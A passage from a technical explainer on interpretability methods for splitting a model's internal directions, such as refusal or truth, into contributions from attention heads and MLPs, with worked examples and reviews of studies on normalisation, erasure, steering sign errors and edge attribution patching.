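Without the check, the uncorrected split would have looked like a reasonable list of heads. The error could also have changed the relative ranking of heads in different layers, because the rescaling factors are specific to each layer.

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) ran the same check on a split of output scores. The parts added up to the model's own score with an average error of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. (A difference of one nat between two answers means that one is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.) The models ran in a 16-bit number format, and its coarse rounding probably explains part of the error. The error is small compared with the typical score of 0.68 nats, but not compared with the contribution of a single head, which never exceeded 0.2.

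The check detects missing terms and wrong scales, but not contributions assigned to the wrong component, because swapping the outputs of two heads leaves the sum unchanged.

### A gap of 10 units

Suppose that the difference-in-means vector has a length of 10. Three heads contribute 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 units, forty more heads contribute 0.05 each, the MLPs contribute 6.0 together, and two heads contribute −0.5 each:

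$$1.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 40 \times 0.05 + 6.0 - 2 \times 0.5 = 10$$

The top three heads write 3.0 units, or 30% of the gap. All the heads together, including the negative ones, write a net 4.0 units, so the top three supply 75% of the heads' net total. Both percentages are correct, but a paper that reports only the 75% gives a very different impression from one that reports the 30%.

A cumulative curve shows more than a single share does. To plot it, we rank the heads from most positive to most negative and add up their contributions as a percentage of the whole gap. The curve reaches 15% after one head, 25% after two and 30% after three. It then rises by half a percentage point per head to 50% after 43 heads. The two negative heads lower it to 40%, and the MLPs contribute the other 60%.

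The curve passes its final value of 40% after only 23 heads. These 23 heads account for the heads' entire net contribution, but only because the remaining 20 positive heads cancel the two negative ones. The number of heads needed to reach a given percentage therefore depends on the total used for comparison. This can be the net total, in which negative contributions count against positive ones, the sum of the positive contributions, or the sum of the absolute values of all contributions.

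It can also help to have one number that describes how spread out the contributions are. The participation ratio divides the square of the sum by the sum of the squares:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k c_k\right)^2}{\sum_k c_k^2}$$

If $n$ heads contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the ratio equals $n$, so it works as an effective number of writers. In the toy model, it is 1 for network A, which has a single writer, and 100 for network B. *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (2026) applies the ratio to attention weights, which are never negative, to estimate how many heads take part in retrieving a piece of text.

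Contributions to a direction can be negative, which makes the ratio misleading. The table gives the three kinds of total for the 45 heads in the example.

| Total used for comparison | Sum | Share of top three heads | Heads needed for 90% | Effective number of writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net, with signs | 4.0 | 75% | 15 | 3.9 |
| Positive contributions only | 5.0 | 60% | 33 | 6.9 |
| Sizes, ignoring signs | 6.0 | 50% | 33 | 8.8 |

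Including the two negative heads lowers the effective number from 6.9 to 3.9, even though more heads now write to the direction. If those heads contributed −2 each instead of −0.5, the net total would be 1.0 and the formula would give about 0.09 writers, which is meaningless. Ignoring the signs avoids this, but counts heads that oppose the direction as heads that build it. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately, with an effective number for each, is safer.

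Shares have a similar weakness, because dividing by a net total near zero makes them very large. Chen and colleagues divide credit among components in proportion to their signed contributions, and they set a minimum value for the denominator to avoid this.

Cancellation in real models can be far larger than in this example. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) counts how many components it takes to reach 90% of the total behind a prediction. In one model, it took tens of components for the net total, but tens of thousands for the total of absolute values. The contributions opposing the prediction were typically 20 times as large as the net total in that model, and about seven times as large across 18 models. Reaching 90% of the positive contributions took a quarter of that model's components. The opposing contributions were spread thinly over many components rather than concentrated in a compact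 rival circuit.

The effective number also depends on how finely a researcher divides the model. If the MLPs in the example count as one writer, the signed formula gives 2.5 writers for the whole gap. If the same 6.0 units come from twelve MLP layers writing 0.5 each, it gives 14.1. Comparing two models or two papers is fair only if both use the same division into writers.

### The procedure and its three choices

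To split a direction, a researcher has to choose which prompts to compare, which token to look at and which layer to stop at. These choices affect the result as much as the arithmetic does.

1. **Choose two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible.** Any other difference between the sets becomes part of the direction, and the heads that respond to it become "writers". Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, shows how much the choice can matter. In a small Qwen model, a direction fitted on affirmative statements, such as "The Sun is a star", separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly. On negated statements it ranked nearly all the pairs the wrong way round. The directions fitted on affirmative and on negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415, so a head that writes towards "true" along one of them may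 well write towards "false" along the other.

2. **Choose the token position.** It should be a token that is the same in both sets. Vicidomini read the activations at the full stop after each statement, and then repeated the measurement without the full stop. The last token was now the answer itself, such as "star" or "planet". Across six models, the embeddings alone then separated true from false slightly better than chance, before any layer had computed anything. In a split, this would appear as a contribution from the embedding that has nothing to do with how the model judges truth. The position also determines what the direction represents, as Zhao and colleagues found when they separated harmfulness at the end of the request from refusal at the end of the prompt.

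3. **Choose the layer.** Components after the chosen layer are not in the sum at all, so an early layer can hide important writers. Siu and colleagues chose the layer at which the direction had the strongest effect on refusal, which left between 27 and 39 terms in each of their models. If a researcher moves the endpoint to a later layer and keeps $v$ the same, the earlier contributions stay as they were and new ones join them. Computing a new difference in means at the later layer changes all of the contributions. One layer can make a real difference. In the 14 models that Vicidomini tested, attention contributed more than the MLPs at the layer where the truth direction was easiest to read, and one layer later the MLP's contribution turned against the direction.

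4. **Run the model on both sets and record what every head and MLP adds to the stream at that position.** If the model normalises the outputs of its components, the recording has to include that step. Record the full stream at the chosen layer as well, for the check.

5. **Compute $r$, scale it to unit length, and project each recorded output onto it.** The difference between the two averages is the component's contribution.

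6. **Compare the sum of the parts with the measured coordinate on every prompt.** If they disagree by more than rounding error, the ranking can't be trusted.

7. **Split the largest heads by source token and the largest MLPs by neuron.** This is usually only worthwhile for the few components at the top of the list, because the number of terms grows very quickly.

8. **Repeat the split on new prompts, with $v$ unchanged.** The difference in means contains some noise from the particular prompts that went into it, and $v$ points partly along that noise. On new prompts the contributions sum to the new gap along $v$, which is usually a little smaller, and heads that owed their rank to chance drop down the list.

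The split holds for each prompt as well as for the average, and the average can hide differences between prompts. A head that writes 10 units on a tenth of the harmful prompts and nothing on the rest has the same average contribution as one that writes 1 unit on all of them. Siu and colleagues point out that a component's average can be near zero either because it writes little or because it writes large amounts of opposite sign on different prompts.

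### How concentrated real splits are

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to rank all of a model's components by their importance to one behaviour. They asked Llama-2 chat models to complete factual statements, such as one about which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in, while forbidding them to say a certain word. Forbidding the correct answer reduced the odds of the model giving it by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding some other word.

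The researchers divided the final stream of the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components: the embedding, 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers) and 32 MLPs. To rank them, they ran a prompt that forbade a wrong answer and replaced one component's output at the last token with its output from the matching prompt that forbade the right answer. They kept the other components' outputs fixed and measured how much the odds of the correct answer changed. Replacing the top 35 components together, 28 heads and 7 MLPs, suppressed the answer as strongly as replacing all 1,057. The 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models have many more components, but the same effect took 36 and 34 of them.

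This is close to an exact split but not the same, because the log-odds of a word are not a linear function of the stream. The effects of single replacements also added up to less than their joint effect. The top 35 components are enough to match the net effect, but more than 35 take part in producing it. Components past the top 35 kept strengthening the suppression, and a group at the bottom of the ranking weakened it again, so the total overshot and came back, as in the example with 10 units.

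The individual heads also had little in common. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, against 0.9% for the rest. The strongest head gave it 57%, but the head ranked twelfth gave it only 0.04%. A head outside the top 35 paid more attention to the forbidden word than the twelfth-ranked head did, and its weights were better suited to suppressing that word. Looking for heads that attend to the forbidden word would therefore have missed some important heads and included some irrelevant ones.

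Gao and Gao used an exact split on a different task. They gave models a dozen sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and then a new sentence to label. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Apart from a shared normaliser, this margin is the coordinate of the final stream along a fixed direction, so it splits among the heads and MLPs in the usual way.

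In Qwen3-4B the average margin was 0.68 nats, so the model gave the right label about twice the probability of the wrong one. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 nats, attention in the nine layers before that 0.14, and the late MLPs −0.11. When the researchers replaced the last sentence with one of the opposite class, the margin fell by 1.33 nats. Attention in the last six layers accounted for 84% of that drop and attention in the nine layers before that for 27%, while the late MLPs offset 19% of it.

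Fourteen heads accounted for half of the direct swing in Qwen3-4B, and 46 accounted for 80% of it. In SmolLM3-3B the numbers were eight and 45. SmolLM3 looks almost twice as concentrated at the 50% threshold but about equally concentrated at 80%, because it has a few stronger heads and a longer tail of weak ones. The 46 heads are 4% of Qwen's 1,152, and the 45 are 8% of SmolLM3's 576.

Gao and Gao explain these numbers by the limit on how much a single head can write. No head in Qwen3-4B contributed more than 0.2 nats directly, so a head's contribution could change by at most 0.4 nats, from +0.2 to −0.2, when the class of the sentence changed. A swing of 1.33 nats therefore requires at least four heads. The model used far more than four, and they leave open why training spread the work so widely. They also call the split an accounting identity that does not test whether a set of heads is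 sufficient. It attributes each part of the answer to the last component that wrote it, which may not be the component that computed it.

For the refusal direction, the most detailed split comes from Reblitz-Richardson's work on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The strongest head, in layer 16, wrote 0.74 units along the direction at the last token before the reply, and the next strongest wrote 0.33. Adjusting each head's score against matched controls changed the scores only slightly. After the adjustment, the strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' total and the top ten for 45%, while reaching 80% took 67 heads. MLPs supplied 38% of everything written along the direction. One of the ten heads with the largest effects wrote against refusal.

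Five of the ten heads attended mainly to instruction tokens, four to content and one to the chat template. None of them read a clean harm signal that it could have copied into the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model is distributed and does not come from a sparse circuit of safety heads.

Siu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion for Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral Small 3.2. They write that refusal is not diffusely encoded and identify sets of 10 to 13 attention layers and MLPs as the mechanism behind it. These sets make up 28 to 48% of the terms in the sum and account for 50 to 63% of the length of the difference-in-means vector. The rest of the length comes from components that each contribute little. The largest single contributions came from attention layers, while the MLPs wrote smaller amounts spread over many layers.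 Two MLPs in Qwen3-4B wrote against the direction.

The two splits differ less than the conclusions suggest. If every term contributed equally, 28 to 48% of the terms would account for 28 to 48% of the vector, so the 50 to 63% they do account for is only moderately concentrated. Siu and colleagues chose their sets by the effect on behaviour, not by the size of the contributions, so the largest terms might account for somewhat more. Their units are also coarser. When an attention layer of Gemma-2-2B makes a large contribution, it may come from one of the layer's heads or from all eight. Their argument that refusal is sparse rests mainly on experiments that intervene on the selected components, and the split alone supports it only weakly.

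## Where an exact split stops explaining behaviour

Splitting a direction shows exactly how much each attention head and MLP wrote along it, at one token and up to one layer. But behaviour also depends on what happens before and after that writing. The components that wrote along the direction were responding to earlier components, which may have determined what they wrote. Most models also rescale the residual stream before later components read it, and some of what was written disappears before the last layer. A component can therefore write a large amount along the direction without affecting behaviour, or strongly affect behaviour through other components while writing nothing along the direction itself.

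### Normalisation

A coordinate of the stream can be split exactly, because the stream is a sum. Output scores are harder to split because a normalisation layer sits between the final stream and the unembedding. This layer divides the vector by a measure of its size, which every component affects. Direct logit attribution records that size in the normal run and treats it as a constant. The contributions then add up to the score, but a component's contribution does not equal the change in the score from removing that component.

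Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how far apart the two quantities are. Let $r$ be the final stream, $c$ the output of one component and $u$ the unembedding vector of a token. The component's direct effect and its attribution are

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{LN}(r)\cdot u - \mathrm{LN}(r-c)\cdot u, \qquad \mathrm{DLA}(c) = \mathrm{LN}_{\text{frozen}}(c)\cdot u$$

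where LN is the normalisation and the frozen version keeps the size from the normal run.

A component's attribution and direct effect can disagree, even under a simplified normalisation that just divides a vector by its length. If the stream is $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the direction is $u = (1, 0)$, the score is 0.6. A component that wrote $(1.5, 2)$, half of the stream, has an attribution of $1.5 / 5 = 0.3$. But removing it leaves $(1.5, 2)$, which points the same way as $r$, so the score stays at 0.6 and the direct effect is zero. If a component wrote $(0, 4)$ instead, its attribution is zero, but removing it leaves $(3, 0)$ and raises the score to 1, so its direct effect is −0.4.

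Baroni and colleagues computed both quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the score of the correct next token. On average, the attribution differed from the direct effect by 49% of the direct effect's typical size. They then trained GPT-2 models of four sizes to work without LayerNorm, replacing the varying size with a fixed average in one normalisation layer at a time and letting the model adjust after each replacement. These models predicted text almost as well as the originals. In the small one, the error fell to zero because the two formulas are identical when the size is constant. The 49% is more useful because it comes from the unmodified model. After extra training without the replacement, the error was 58%.

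Some neurons affect the output mainly by changing the size of the vector that LayerNorm normalises. In the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium, a few "confidence neurons" have large output vectors that change all the output scores by about the same amount, so splitting the difference between two tokens' scores attributes almost none of it to them. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activation of any one of the top three with its mean, the original model's predictions got worse, but the replacement had no effect in the model without LayerNorm.

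Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. This method uses gradients to estimate the effect of activation patching without running every patch. Baroni and colleagues conclude that its errors probably come from the other nonlinear parts of the network. So making LayerNorm's scale constant makes the direct effect exact, but doesn't help predict what happens when a change passes through later attention layers and MLPs.

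The coordinate along an internal direction such as refusal avoids the first problem if the researcher reads it directly from the stream. But most models normalise the stream before it reaches the components that act on the direction. A coordinate of 6 reaches them as 3 if the stream's size is 2, and as 2 if its size is 3. Two prompts can therefore have identical contributions from every head but different effects, because something unrelated to the direction made one stream larger.

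In models such as OLMo-3, which normalise the outputs of attention layers and MLPs instead of their inputs, all the heads in a layer share one scale, so each head's contribution to the split depends on what the other heads write. If two heads write $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ and the model rescales their sum to length 1, they contribute $(0.6, 0)$ and $(0, 0.8)$. Removing the second head changes the first head's contribution from $(0.6, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, although the first head's own computation is the same. Multiplying each head's output by the recorded factor, as Reblitz-Richardson did, makes the parts add up, but it doesn't predict what the remaining heads would contribute if one were removed.

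### Components that only pass a signal on

A component has a direct effect through the vector it writes and an indirect effect through later components that read this vector and write something in response. The split measures only direct contributions, so it can completely hide a bottleneck.

Suppose a head in layer 3 detects harm in a request and writes one unit along a direction $u$, at right angles to the refusal direction $v$. One hundred later heads read $u$, and each responds by writing 0.1 units along $v$. The split along $v$ lists the hundred later heads and gives the early one a contribution of zero, but removing the early head stops all 10 units. A long list of writers is therefore weak evidence that no small set of components controls the behaviour. In OLMo-3, it took 67 heads to reach 80% of what the heads wrote along the refusal direction, but all 67 could in principle be responding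 to a handful of earlier components. Nor does a short list show that the circuit is localised, because a single head that writes the whole coordinate along $v$ may be combining weak signals from a hundred sources.

A researcher can work backwards by splitting the input of each important writer in the same way, but only until they reach an MLP. For example, a neuron might output zero until its input exceeds 3, and then output the excess. If two earlier heads each supply 2 units, the input is 4 and the output is 1. Removing either head reduces the output to zero, so each appears to be responsible for all of it, and the two effects add up to twice the output. The arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide the output between the heads, so the researcher has to choose a rule.

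Chen and colleagues hold each neuron's activation at its value in the normal run and share the credit in proportion to the inputs, which gives each head a half. At an attention head, they split the credit equally among the query, the key and the value. They treat each normalisation layer's scale as a constant. They report that their results are stable when they vary some of these choices, but the choices are still conventions.

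Components can also receive a lot of credit without being specific to the task. Chen and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice", a task for which earlier researchers had established a circuit by patching. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit, and they received just as much when Chen and colleagues removed the task by changing the prompt so that no name appeared twice. After this change, components from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the credited inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often. The first layer seems to supply a constant background that every prediction uses and that has nothing to do with picking the right name.

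### Looking for the source in the weights

Patching a relay's activation into another run also transfers what upstream components computed. Sun and colleagues try to separate relays from sources by patching weights instead of activations.

The method needs two models with the same architecture: a base model and a version trained further on some capability, here following instructions. It first computes a difference-in-means direction for the capability from the specialised model's activations on prompts with and without the instruction. It then runs both models on the same prompt and measures how well each model's activation aligns with that direction. The difference in alignment between the two models is the gap to explain.

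Next they copy the weights of a single component from the specialised model into the base model and rerun the prompt. For a head they copy the query and output matrices, and for a neuron its input and output weights. The component's score is the share of the gap that the transplant closes:

$$E_w(c) = \text{average of } \frac{F(\text{base with } c\text{'s new weights}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{specialised}) - F(\text{base})}$$

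where $F$ is the alignment with the direction. A head that merely relays an upstream signal should score low. With its new weights it still sits in the base model, where the upstream signal is missing, so it has nothing to relay. If the researchers patch in the head's activation instead, the signal arrives ready-made and the head looks important. Running every neuron separately would take too long, so they use gradients to shortlist neurons and check the best candidates exactly.

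Sun and colleagues combine both kinds of patching to study instruction following. In their account, components in shallow layers are the candidate sources, attention heads in the middle layers collect their signals and route them into the direction, and later modules turn the result into text. Splitting the direction at the middle layers would rank those attention heads highest and could miss the sources.

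The method finds only what the extra training changed. If the base model already contains a component that produces the behaviour, transplanting its nearly identical weights will close almost none of the gap. This limits the method's use for refusal, since base models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests. The method can also miss changed components that produce the behaviour only together, because the basic test swaps one at a time.

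### Components that erase

Elhage and colleagues had seen hints that some components delete what earlier ones wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) traces a case in detail in GELU-4L, a small four-layer transformer, where later components delete the output of one of the eight heads in the first layer.

To follow the head's output through the network, they measured how much of it the stream still contained at each later point:

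$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

where $b$ is the head's output and $a$ is the stream. The ratio is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when nothing of it remains. On 300 samples of text it was close to 1 through the first two layers and then dropped almost to zero at the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads there were writing in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the first head's output in the median case.

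Janiak and colleagues tested whether these six heads wrote in that direction because of the first head's output. They subtracted that output from the input that the six heads copy from, and changed nothing else. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the six heads were mostly responding to what the first head had written.

An exact split still credits the first head with everything it wrote and the erasing heads with a matching negative amount. The sum is right, but the list of large contributors is misleading. Janiak and colleagues used this to build examples in which attribution fails. The first head's output happens to line up with the unembedding vectors of a few tokens, including "bottom". On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom", attribution credited the head with favouring that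 word. When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its credit stayed the same, so the head was not using the prompt to choose the word. The credit of four other high-ranking heads changed sharply in the same test.

Measuring the gap between two sets of prompts avoids this problem, because a constant output and the erasure it triggers both cancel. But a head can still write different amounts on the two sets and have its output erased before anything important reads it. A head can also affect behaviour even when its net trace at the end is close to zero. The first head's output was available for two layers before it was erased, and any component that read it there could have acted on it.

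Janiak and colleagues stress that they studied one head in one small model. *Through the Looking Glass* has since measured something similar in a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small. A vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end of the network, while one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. So when a split ends late in the network, the contributions from early layers are the least reliable.

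### A test on sign errors in mathematics

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) compared attribution with intervention in much larger models. They studied a one-token mistake, a wrong plus or minus sign in otherwise correct working. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus instead of a plus while computing a determinant, did the remaining steps correctly, and got 323 instead of 83.

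The researchers tested five open models, Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, on two tasks, determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. From 18,145 solutions, they kept wrong ones whose first incorrect number was wrong only in sign, and matched them with correct ones. This left 1,000 cases for exploration and 2,253 held-out cases. For each case, they fed the model its own solution up to the token before the sign and measured the lead, the score of the sign the model wrote minus the score of the other sign.

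Agarwal and colleagues computed the direction from the model's weights. They subtracted the plus token's unembedding vector from the minus token's, adjusted the result for the final normalisation layer's weights and scaled it to unit length. Attributing the lead to components is then the same as splitting the final stream along this direction.

Before scoring any held-out data for a model, they fixed the layers to edit, six predictions and, for nearly every prediction, a numerical threshold for success. Of the 29 predictions with a threshold, 23 succeeded. Four of the six failures narrowly missed their thresholds in Gemma, where the layers chosen in advance were not the strongest. For Phi-4 they predicted that steering would fail, so its successes include several expected null results. They added the Llama steering test on determinants after fixing the plan for that model, and they label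 it exploratory.

#### Heads with credit and no effect, and the reverse

In Phi-4, one head in layer 36 of 40 had the largest attribution of any head in the study. On the exploration errors, it contributed 2.89 logits to the wrong sign's lead on determinants and 3.99 on integration by parts, more than any MLP in the model. Setting its output to zero lowered the lead by only 0.46 logits on determinants and 0.23 on integration by parts. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the lead changed by +0.01 and −0.04 logits. No answer changed its sign.

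Deleting the head removed the vector it wrote, but the lead barely changed, so the components after it, or the final rescaling, must have made up for nearly all of the loss. Only the MLP of the same layer and three further layers come after this head, so a split can fail to predict the effect of deleting a component even when that component is very near the output.

The opposite happened in Gemma, where the late attention heads had direct contributions of about zero but removing them changed the lead. On the 73 held-out integration errors, removing one head in layer 60 lowered the lead by 0.45 logits, and removing another raised it by 0.51. Removing all the heads ranked as pushing towards the written sign lowered it by 0.80 and flipped five answers. Agarwal and colleagues explain that these heads act through the MLPs that read their output. They also argue that the MLPs matter more, because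 removing five MLP layers together lowered the lead by 1.73, but that figure covers only cases with a lead of at least 2. Across all 73 cases, removing those layers lowered it by 0.91, only slightly more than the 0.80 from removing the heads.

#### One direction, very different results

To steer, the researchers edited the output $m$ of two late MLP layers at the token before the sign, with $d$ as the unit sign direction:

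$$m' = m - \alpha\,(m \cdot d)\,d$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this removes the output's component along the direction. At $\alpha = 3$ it turns a push of 1.5 towards minus into a push of 3 towards plus, so it is considerably stronger than an ablation.

The table compares how late each model settles on the sign with how often the edit at $\alpha = 3$ flipped a wrongly written minus in held-out cases. "Late" is the share of errors whose lead peaks in the last quarter of the layers, among errors with a final lead of at least 2 logits.

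| Model | Late, determinants | Flipped, determinants | Late, integration | Flipped, integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 17 of 41 | 70% | 15 of 28 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 39 of 114 | 95% | 39 of 56 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 6 of 25 | 100% | 10 of 25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 42 of 121 | 97% | 13 of 14 |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 5 of 122 | 100% | 3 of 68 |

A random direction of the same strength flipped 1 of 923 wrongly written minuses across both sets of data, so the flips depend on this direction and not on disturbance in general. But in Llama the edit removes minus signs whether they are right or wrong. On determinants that Llama had solved correctly, it broke 131 of 138 minuses and none of 72 pluses. In Mistral it also broke 42 of 53 correct pluses. The result of 13 out of 14 is therefore evidence that the direction controls the sign, but not that the model computes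 its errors separately from its correct answers.

In Llama, a group of layers can also matter more than any one of its members. Removing the sign direction from five late MLP layers together cut the lead on held-out integration errors by 7.09 logits, from 14.61 to 7.52. The largest drop from a single layer was 3.46. For forty random sets of five layers, the average drop was 0.29 and none exceeded 0.96.

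#### Why the edit failed in Phi-4

On determinants, the edit lowered Phi-4's lead for the wrong sign by 8.8 logits on average, about twice the 4.5-logit drop in Llama. But Phi-4 started with a larger lead. On the exploration data, its median lead was 17.8 logits on determinants, against about 0.5 to 7.5 for most of the other sets of cases. The edit cut the lead roughly in half, so only the answers with the smallest initial leads flipped.

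The writing was also spread across layers. Fifteen MLPs between layers 24 and 39 pushed towards the written sign, and the two edited layers supplied only 19% of the positive MLP contributions on determinants and 26% on integration by parts. Increasing $\alpha$ to 12 in a single layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, but Agarwal and colleagues regard this as overpowering the model rather than controlling it.

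The lead is the coordinate of the final stream along the sign direction, divided by the stream's scale. Subtracting enough of this direction just before the output would therefore flip the sign in any of the five models, including Phi-4. The edit that failed in Phi-4 changed two layers out of fifteen. The experiment tests whether the layers that attribution picks out are a good place to intervene, and it does not settle whether a direction can control the sign.

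Its title also depends on a loose meaning of localisation. Agarwal and colleagues call a sign decision localised when the lead peaks in the last quarter of the network (ten layers in Phi-4). Nearly any choice between two output tokens may look localised by this standard. When the models solved 48 plain subtraction problems, four of the five had a late peak on every problem. A stricter meaning requires a small set of components to be sufficient, necessary and better than random sets, and Phi-4's sign decision is not localised in that sense. Removing its five selected MLP layers lowered the lead on held-out determinants by 0.19 logits, while removing random sets of five lowered it by 2.70 on average. The study therefore provides little evidence against the idea that a behaviour with a small circuit is easy to steer. It does undermine the common assumption that an edit will work in the layers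 with the most credit.

A more complete split shows that credit in Phi-4 is spread almost evenly across the late layers, which would have been a warning against expecting a localised circuit. But it would not have predicted that mean-ablating the fifteen layers with the most credit lowered the lead on determinants by only 1.34 logits. The method may partly explain this, because mean ablation keeps a layer's average output. If some of these layers push towards minus on almost every problem, their average output does too. The rest of the explanation is presumably attention, which supplied 22 to 29% of the credit, and components that changed their output to compensate.

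### What needs an intervention

The split is enough to support claims about how much each component wrote along the direction. It can show that no head wrote more than a few per cent of a coordinate, that attention wrote more than the MLPs, or that some heads wrote against the direction. If someone proposes that a single "safety head" writes most of the refusal coordinate at a given layer and token, and the split gives this head 5%, we can reject the proposal without an ablation.

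Claims about what would happen if something changed need an experiment, and the right experiment depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence needed beyond the split |
|---|---|
| A component's output is still present several layers later | The later stream's projection onto that output, which requires no intervention |
| The behaviour depends on a component | Ablating or patching the component, with a comparison against others chosen at random |
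| A component computes the signal and does not just relay it | Interventions on earlier components, or a weight transplant if a suitable pair of models exists |
| A small set of components is enough for the behaviour | A run in which only that set keeps its normal activations |
| Editing a particular layer will control the behaviour | Steering at that layer, with a random direction of equal strength as a control |

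Researchers testing an intervention also need to measure the behaviour, not just the score behind it. In Phi-4 the lead fell by almost nine logits, but about 97% of the wrong minuses remained. A researcher who looked only at the lead would have concluded that the edit worked better in Phi-4 than in Llama.

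## Tracing what builds a direction and what acts on it

An exact split shows which components wrote a coordinate, but not what those components were responding to or what later components do with the result. To find out, researchers intervene on the connections between components, called edges. Each component has an edge to every later one, because the later one reads a residual stream that includes the earlier one's output. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and larger models have hundreds of thousands. Activation patching needs a separate run for each edge on each prompt, so most circuit searches estimate the effects from gradients and run real interventions only at the end.

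### Scoring every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, uses the same clean and corrupted runs as activation patching. Let $o_p$ be the output of component $p$ in the clean run and $o'_p$ its output in the corrupted run. Let $M$ be the number that measures the behaviour, such as the score of one token minus the score of another. The gradient $\nabla_q M$ measures how fast $M$ changes when the input of a later component $q$ changes slightly. EAP scores the edge from $p$ to $q$ as

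$$S(p \to q) = (o'_p - o_p)\cdot \nabla_q M$$

The score estimates how much $M$ would change if $q$ received the corrupted output of $p$ while everything else stayed clean. Scoring every edge in the model takes only one corrupted run, one clean run and one backward pass.

The estimate assumes that $M$ keeps changing at the same rate as in the clean run. Suppose an edge delivers 3 units to a component whose effect on $M$ stops growing after 1 unit. Corrupting the edge cuts the delivery to 0, and $M$ falls by 1. But the gradient at 3 units is 0, so EAP gives this important edge a score of 0.

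Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this by averaging the gradient over a series of blends between the two prompts. Their method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG:

$$S_{\mathrm{IG}}(p \to q) = (o'_p - o_p)\cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \nabla_q M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{T}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $T$ is the number of steps. They found that five steps were enough. Some later researchers take the gradient at the midpoint of each step, which is more accurate. In the example, the midpoints of the five steps are 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7 units. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so its average is 0.4 and the score is $(0 - 3) \times 0.4 = -1.2$, close to the true change of −1.

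EAP-IG is still an approximation, partly because it takes few steps. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that it also gives every step the same weight, even though activations deeper in the network can move unevenly as the method blends the prompts' embeddings. They instead weight each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step. They proved that this ranks edges correctly whenever the measured quantity is a sum of separate branches, and that EAP-IG can get the order wrong.

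Blending also weakens all the signals at once, whereas patching changes one edge at a time. Suppose two heads each supply 1 unit to a component that needs only 1. Patching either head alone changes nothing. EAP-IG gives each head a score of −0.5, because both signals shrink together along the path and, past the halfway point, supply less than the component needs. The score is wrong as an estimate of single-edge patching, but it is arguably more useful for finding a circuit. This may partly explain why EAP-IG found circuits as good as or better than EAP's on all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried in GPT-2 Small, even though it did not consistently estimate patching effects more accurately.

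The scores only produce a ranking. To test a candidate circuit, Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt and give each component $q$ the input

$$\sum_{p}\left[\,c_{pq}\,o_p + (1 - c_{pq})\,o'_p\,\right]$$

where $c_{pq}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it is not, and $o_p$ is the output of $p$ in the current run. The resulting value of $M$ gives the circuit's faithfulness $F$, and the reverse run, with only the circuit corrupted, gives $N$. Both are real runs of the model, so gradient errors can lead the search to poor edges but can't inflate the final result. They can make a circuit look worse than the best one available, though. On a task about completing a sentence with the right name, circuits built from real patching scores soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6.

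More than one circuit may pass the test. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, recommends EAP-IG as the default method, but Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that EAP-IG and a rival attribution method mostly chose different components. Of all the components in either method's circuit for a task, only 23% were in both. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%, largely because they contained the same MLPs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced part of the instability to the models themselves. In GPT-2 Small the exact effect of patching an edge varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often about half the mean, and EAP's estimates varied still more. Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates for the same grammar task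 activated circuits with almost no overlap. Requests that a model refuses vary far more than grammar templates do, so it would be surprising if refusal had a single circuit that one search could find.

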